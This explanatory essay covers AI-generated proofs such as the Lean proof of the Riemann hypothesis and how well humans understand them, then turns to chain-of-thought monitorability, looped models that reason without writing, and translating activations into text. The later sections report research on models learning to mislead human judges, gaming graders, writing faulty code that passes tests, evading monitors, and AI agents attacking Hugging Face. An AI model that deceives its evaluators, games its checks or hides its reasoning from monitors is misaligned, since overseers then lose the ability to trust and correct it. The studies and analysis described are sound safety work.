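Much of Alpöge's code turned out to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and one of about 76,000 that is meant to be short. Volunteers had already tried deleting unused code automatically, but this removed only about 8%. Sernau replaced the definitions with their full contents to get one long argument, looked for shortcuts across all of it, and then put definitions back in. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

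The compact version would take 21 hours to read at one line a second, but Sernau's team said no mathematician had read all of it.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) defines the *de Bruijn factor* as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared a 1,155-page account of Alpöge's proof in ordinary mathematical language. At 40 lines a page, the original 17 million lines of code are nearly 400 times as long as that account, and the compact code is less than twice as long. There is therefore far less to understand than the length of the original code suggests.

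People who formalise a proof often start from a "blueprint", a map of its statements and how they depend on one another (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). Volunteers can then write the code piece by piece. With the Riemann proof, mathematicians already had the code and needed to reconstruct the blueprint. In Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević had several dozen AI agents work on this for four days. Mathematicians gave the agents hundreds of prompts to stop them getting lost.

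Slijepčević says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten summaries of the proof appeared within a day of its release but covered only the outer 15% to 20%. The most valuable ideas seemed to be in the construction of the theta lifts, under many layers of logic. His team also found that key steps used results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code did not mention. He says mathematicians now understand the key elements well. A professional could check the whole proof by reading it, but would probably need several years.

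Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. His fuller account runs to 265 pages and is unfinished, because several intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Another project has produced 1,687 pages. As of December, no journal had published a complete, readable account, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

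The shortest account, Holtz's six-page *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), considers a weighted sum over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. If the average of these samples stays below a ceiling, the hypothesis must be true. This corresponds to the second step of the plan. Holtz says that the note does not derive the ceiling, which is the hard part. MeteoWeb presented the note as finally making the heart of the discovery accessible, but readers of the note learn only why such a ceiling would be enough.

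Both Alpöge and Slijepčević expect someone to find a much shorter proof, so the present difficulty may last only a few years. If no one does, the existing proof could be an example of something that people can understand in principle, as Deutsch argues, but hardly ever in practice.

### Results that people did understand

Claude had already produced a much more readable result about the same zeros. In August 2026 it proved that at least 67.2% of them lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Anthropic reports that one of its employees, Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the full hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they reviewed one another's work.

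Claude wrote up the result as a paper. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied it and wrote a shorter note for experts, and two outside specialists examined it. Claude then revised the paper to make the proof clearer.

Other mathematicians were soon working on the same result. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include a new proof from September and an improvement to 67.35% from October. In November, Ye (2026) gave another proof in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, based on two older papers. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined their methods "26 years before Claude". If so, people could have reached this result, and it was probably easy to absorb because experts already knew its ingredients.

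An algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem is better evidence that people can understand ideas they did not come up with. The problem is to connect a set of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, given the cost of a cable between each pair. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their role was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

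People can check some AI results with almost no explanation. In July, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when a set of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. Checking the counterexample takes only the algebra to compute one determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output. This proves the conjecture false but may not explain why it is false.

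Other proofs from 2026 will take more work to understand. In August Alpöge posted a hundred-page proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which would let mathematicians describe it with complex numbers. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P ≠ NP problem. They prove that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent for large tables of numbers. Aaronson reports that both proofs come with versions in Lean, which a computer can check, so people can rely on the results while they try to understand the proofs.

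### How mathematicians have responded

On 11 September, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They considered solving problems only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

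The Riemann proof fits their complaint closely. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions and some more favourable ones. Terence Tao noted that there is at least a human author to consult. IBTimes Australia reports that James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

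Conrad's objection has some merit, because Alpöge left other people to do much of the explaining. But waiting until he understood everything could have taken years. Releasing the code let teams in several countries start immediately, and within two weeks they had produced far more explanation than one person could have written.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is experimenting with new submission rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, which are public and carry their names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as in earlier years.

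A video is a reasonable but weak test of understanding, because an author could read out an explanation written by a model. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. Lance Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a separate group of theory faculty has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them.

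Mathematicians also disagree about credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its rules, which its president says date from "a pre-AI era", require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

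### Explanations that persuade without being right

When no kernel can check an explanation, people have to judge it partly by whether it convinces them, and training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to win human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. The models did not get better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems. Some models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty code that still passed simple tests.

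To see the effect of such a change, let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that people accept, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they accept. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

*ct* / (*ct* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

Suppose half the answers are correct and people accept 80% of the correct ones. If they also accept 40% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 67% chance of being correct. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises by 24 points to 64%, that chance falls to 56%, which is little better than the 50% chance for an answer nobody has checked.

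In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to give answers that are easier to check, using school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker model, the verifier, judged whether they were right. In some runs the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the verifier trained on both kinds of solution.

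As this training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. The method therefore helps if developers reward correct answers, but it also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. The method also needs an answer key, which exists for school problems but not for new scientific questions.

Newer work suggests the underlying problem remains. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. If the grader is a person in a hurry, a model like this may write whatever looks right to them.

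A certified theorem can come with a wrong explanation, because the kernel checks the Lean code and not the English account of it. AI helped write most of the long accounts of the Riemann proof, and no independent reader has fully reviewed the two longest. Alpöge warns that where Claude is the expert, he is paraphrasing an AI summary that "might make zero sense". *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* used two automatic methods to label each file with its area of mathematics. The methods agreed only about half the time, so at least one of them often gets even a file's subject wrong.

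People can also persuade others that a correct proof is wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a self-described graduate student in physics claimed to have found a potentially fatal flaw, and accounts with large followings spread the claim. Singal reports that the student kept making the claim after the Lean and Mathlib statement, while the proof passed every check by experts. Few readers could have assessed either side's mathematics, but anyone with a powerful enough computer could run the checker.

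Researchers could measure how reliably a reader's approval indicates that an explanation in words is correct. They could plant an error in half the copies of an explanation, give the copies to readers at random and ask whether the argument is sound. If readers approved the faulty copies as often as the sound ones, their approval would be no evidence that the explanation was right.

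## Does what a system says show how it reached its answer?

What a system says shows only part of how it reached its answer. Language models do much of their hardest reasoning in writing, which people can read. But the newest models can solve harder problems without writing anything down, and researchers cannot yet reliably translate their activations into words.

### Why models reason in words

A language model produces each token by going through a fixed number of rounds of arithmetic, called layers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number at around 100 for a leading model. A hard problem can need more steps in a row than that. The chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result, read it back and go through all its layers again.

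Suppose a small model can't multiply 47 by 68 in one pass. It can use its written output as working memory, writing that 47 × 60 is 2,820 and 47 × 8 is 376, then adding the two to get 3,196.

OpenAI introduced this technique in 2024 to make its models more capable, and it turned out to help with safety too. In 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and outputs. Thousands of agents may write millions of pages, more than people can read, so developers usually have another AI model do most of the reading.

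Customers see less of a model's reasoning than its developers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Someone who reads a summary has to trust that it matches the chain of thought, and that the chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer.

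### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

A student can guess an answer and then write out a method they never used. Altering a model's notes can help show whether it has done the same. If someone changes 376 to 386 and the model answers 3,206, it was using that line. If it still answers 3,196, it either noticed the error or got the result some other way. Understanding AI points out that nobody has established that the chain of thought fully reflects how models reason.

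*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes it is enough if a reader can tell the important things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm, even if its notes don't fully match how it reached its answer. For example, a programming agent's notes might leave out most of how it wrote a function but still show that it plans to delete a test it can't pass. By this standard, the leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly readable, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. That makes sense, because a model that depends on its notes has to put the important steps in them.

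Nothing guarantees that models' reasoning will stay readable. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes it to "good fortune rather than inevitability" and lists several ways training could spoil it. For instance, if developers accidentally reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what its activations compute.

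### What a word leaves out

A language model has to reduce a lot of computation to one token at a time. A large model might have a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and activations of 8,192 numbers. One token then carries at most log₂200,000, or about 17.6 bits. If each number is stored in 16 bits, the activations from one layer for that token take up 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, about 7,400 times as many.

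The difference in usable information is probably much smaller. A tiny change in an activation usually doesn't affect the result, and the numbers contain overlapping information. If all 8,192 were copies of a single 16-bit number, they would still take up 131,072 bits but hold only 16 bits of information.

The model also keeps intermediate results, not only its words. When it processes a new token, layer 50 can use what layer 49 produced for all the earlier tokens. But in an ordinary model, layer 100's output can reach layer 1 only through the token the model chose. This limits how many steps in a row a model can take before it has to put something into words.

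### Reasoning without writing

Developers can loosen that limit by sending activations back to an earlier layer instead of turning them into a token. This is a form of latent reasoning, and a model built this way is called a looped model. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so it takes eight steps. In general, if *k* layers run *L* times each and *m* layers run once, the model takes *m* + *kL* steps, which here is 2 + 2 × 3.

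Looped models are attractive because they need less memory than ordinary models with the same number of steps, so they cost less to run. According to 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a 2025 paper from Google found that a model with *k* layers looped *L* times came close to an ordinary model with *kL* layers on many reasoning tasks. The article also describes a model with 3.5 billion parameters that supposedly performed like one with 50 billion after enough loops. That comparison may concern the amount of computation rather than the quality of the answers, so it is weak evidence that looping improves accuracy.

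Looping gives a model more time to work with what it has learned, but adds no knowledge. It also uses computing power that the model could have used to write more. With enough power for 24,000 layer runs, a 120-layer model can write 200 tokens, or only 100 if it runs every layer twice. Models also learned to reason partly from people's written reasoning, which teaches them to work in words. Astral Codex Ten therefore argues that developers can't yet train a model to loop until it has finished a whole problem.

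At least one leading developer already uses looping. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a design called *recurrent depth*, in which activations return to an earlier layer before the model writes each token. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that in OpenAI's simulations an average task took roughly 40 minutes, down from 75 with the previous model. That saving comes from all the differences between the two models, so it doesn't measure what looping contributed.

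In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, responded to the alarm by saying that the number of steps its current models take between one token and the next is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for example, Astra could take at most 240 steps per token. Reasoning that needs thousands of steps would still have to pass through words many times. This is reassuring about Astra, but its successors could loop far more between tokens.

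### How much can models do without notes?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that the model Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. These times are only estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold increase is too large to dismiss as estimation error.

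In another test, which Understanding AI cites, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without notes were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If Fable 5.1 succeeded half the time, its odds would be 1 and Astra's 8.6, so Astra would succeed about 90% of the time. If Fable 5.1 succeeded 10% of the time, Astra would succeed about 49%.

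In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), based on 25 interviews with experts, warned that AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI and OpenAI have also found that recent models are better at avoiding monitors in tests. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for catching misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

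Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubts that looping explains Astra's shorter chains of thought. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and rechecks its work less, so it needs to write less before answering. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* gives one of Raschka's examples. In OpenAI's previous model family, Luna needed 80% more tokens than Sol to do about as well, and nobody concluded that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

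Experiments on two looped models called Ouro give this view some support. When researchers changed the number of loops, the amount of written reasoning stayed about the same on most tasks (*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026)). But between four loops and eight, changes in length had no significant correlation with changes in how easily a monitor could follow the models, so a chain of thought could stay just as long while becoming less informative.

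OpenAI's own study points to a more general cause. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models reason better without notes when they have lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives probability *q*ᵢ to the token that actually comes *i*th in a text of *n* tokens, its perplexity is 2 to the power of

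(1/*n*) Σ log₂(1/*q*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A plausible reason for the link is that good prediction sometimes requires calculation that the model doesn't write out. To predict what follows "47 × 68 =" in a textbook, a model has to do the multiplication before it writes the next token.

Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2, according to OpenAI figures discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The timing fits the jump in reasoning without notes, though perplexity scores are hard to compare between models with different vocabularies. Wang and colleagues found that some design changes improve reasoning without notes, so looping may well contribute. But if better prediction is a large part of the cause, banning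 looping would not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

### Will language become only the last step?

Models could also skip words when they work with each other. Normally one agent writes a message and another reads it. If both are copies of the same model, the first could hand over its activations instead, and the second could continue from them as if it had processed the text itself. Two different models would need a converter, because the same activation may represent different things in each.

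The main gain would be speed, since the first model would not have to write the message token by token and the second would not have to process that text. But the message would be much larger. For the model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and 100 layers, 100 tokens take up at most 1,760 bits. The activations for those tokens take up about 13 million bits at a single layer and 1.3 billion, or about 160 megabytes, across all layers. A fast connection inside a data centre could carry that easily, but a person could not read it. Astra's looping happens within one model, so it is not an example of this kind of exchange.

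Ribbonfarm's 2023 essay *Life After Language* predicts that machines will communicate in their own internal language and that human language will become a "last-mile" product, used mainly to talk to people. It also imagines that each person might speak a private language with their assistant, making 8 billion such languages.

There are early signs that machines can drift away from human language. Wang and Wen (2025), in *Building a Unified AI-Centric Language System*, recall that Facebook's negotiating chatbots once developed a shorthand that people could not follow. They propose deliberately designing a language for AI. It would have no irregular forms, and every sentence would have exactly one meaning, unlike "I saw the man with the telescope", which leaves open who has the telescope. Software would translate a user's request into this language and translate the answer back. They expect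 the language to save computing power but have not tested it. They suggest starting by training one small model on a toy version of the language and an identical model on English.

Unlike an exchange of activations, a designed language could have a dictionary and a grammar, so people could learn to read it, or at least check a translation. Its exactness might even make some messages easier to check than English ones, as with Lean.

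Brian Slesinsky, a reader of the Ribbonfarm essay, gave several reasons why machines might keep using English with each other. There is plenty of English text to train on, and companies don't have to agree on a new standard. A new model can read what an old one wrote. People can also read the records when something goes wrong or when two companies end up in court. These are good reasons for systems from different companies to keep using words, but they are weaker when one company runs a thousand copies of one model and can change them all at once.

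If machines used words only for the last step, language could still be the main interface. People would ask for things and receive answers in English. But they could not discover that an answer was wrong by reading the steps that led to it, since those steps would not be in words.

### The cost of keeping reasoning in words

Developers have some control over how much of a model's reasoning stays readable. According to OpenAI research described by the Russian business site Инк, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power, which means higher costs and slower answers for a company that handles millions of requests.

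A company that accepts this disadvantage alone may lose customers to one that does not. An agreement that covers all the main competitors could solve this problem, as it could in the race to build superhuman AI. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, later worked at OpenAI and pushed for such commitments across the industry. OpenAI dismissed them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak believes his warnings about monitoring were the reason. OpenAI denies this and accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information.

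In a joint letter, the three argued that companies should not make changes that further reduce monitorability while they still depend on it for safety. Pachocki agrees with much of this in principle. He is another author of the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report how readable their models' reasoning is (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). He has also said that he wants to avoid a race towards models that nobody can monitor. They disagree mainly about how much readability a company may give up for a better model, and nobody has set a limit.

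### Translating activations into text

If models write less, people will need another way to find out what they are computing. Anthropic already had tools for studying activations, but experts had to interpret the complicated output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that explains activations in ordinary English.

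The method uses two modules, each based on a language model. The first, *V*, receives a list of activations *h* and writes a description, *V*(*h*). The second, *R*, predicts *h* from that description alone. Training adjusts both modules together to make *R*(*V*(*h*)) as close as possible to *h*. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions, which is useful because nobody knows what they are.

Comparing the recovered numbers with the originals also tests the description. If the description were vague or irrelevant, *R*'s numbers would be far from the originals. A good score therefore shows that the description captured a lot of what distinguishes these activations from others. It can't preserve every detail of 8,192 numbers, because a description of 100 tokens carries at most 1,760 bits.

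Even if *R* recovers the numbers very well, the words may not mean what a reader thinks they mean. Because the two modules train together, they could in principle settle on a code in which "harbour" stands for arithmetic. *R* would still recover the numbers, but the code would mislead readers, much as Gemma's use of "lack" to mean "brief" would.

Dubach adds in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that translations can contain false claims and that they change with the layer researchers examine. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, translations indicated that the model had registered it was being evaluated. Dubach recommends confirming themes like this one independently before relying on them. For example, researchers could weaken the relevant pattern in the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. They could also train a model to have a particular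 goal, then ask people who don't know the goal to identify it from the translations.

Dubach warns that if developers rewarded models for activations with harmless-looking translations, they would encourage the models to satisfy the reader. The translations would then be weaker evidence, just as a chain of thought is weaker evidence after a grader has rewarded how it looks.

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, announced that it would shift its focus to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough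 to be a primary defence.

A monitor used as the primary defence would have to be very reliable because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a harmful plan, and a monitor catches 90% of these plans but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tasks. In a million tasks it would catch 900 plans, miss 100 and raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. People could use such a monitor to decide which tasks to investigate, then check each alarm against the model's actions and written reasoning. This check becomes harder when the model writes less.
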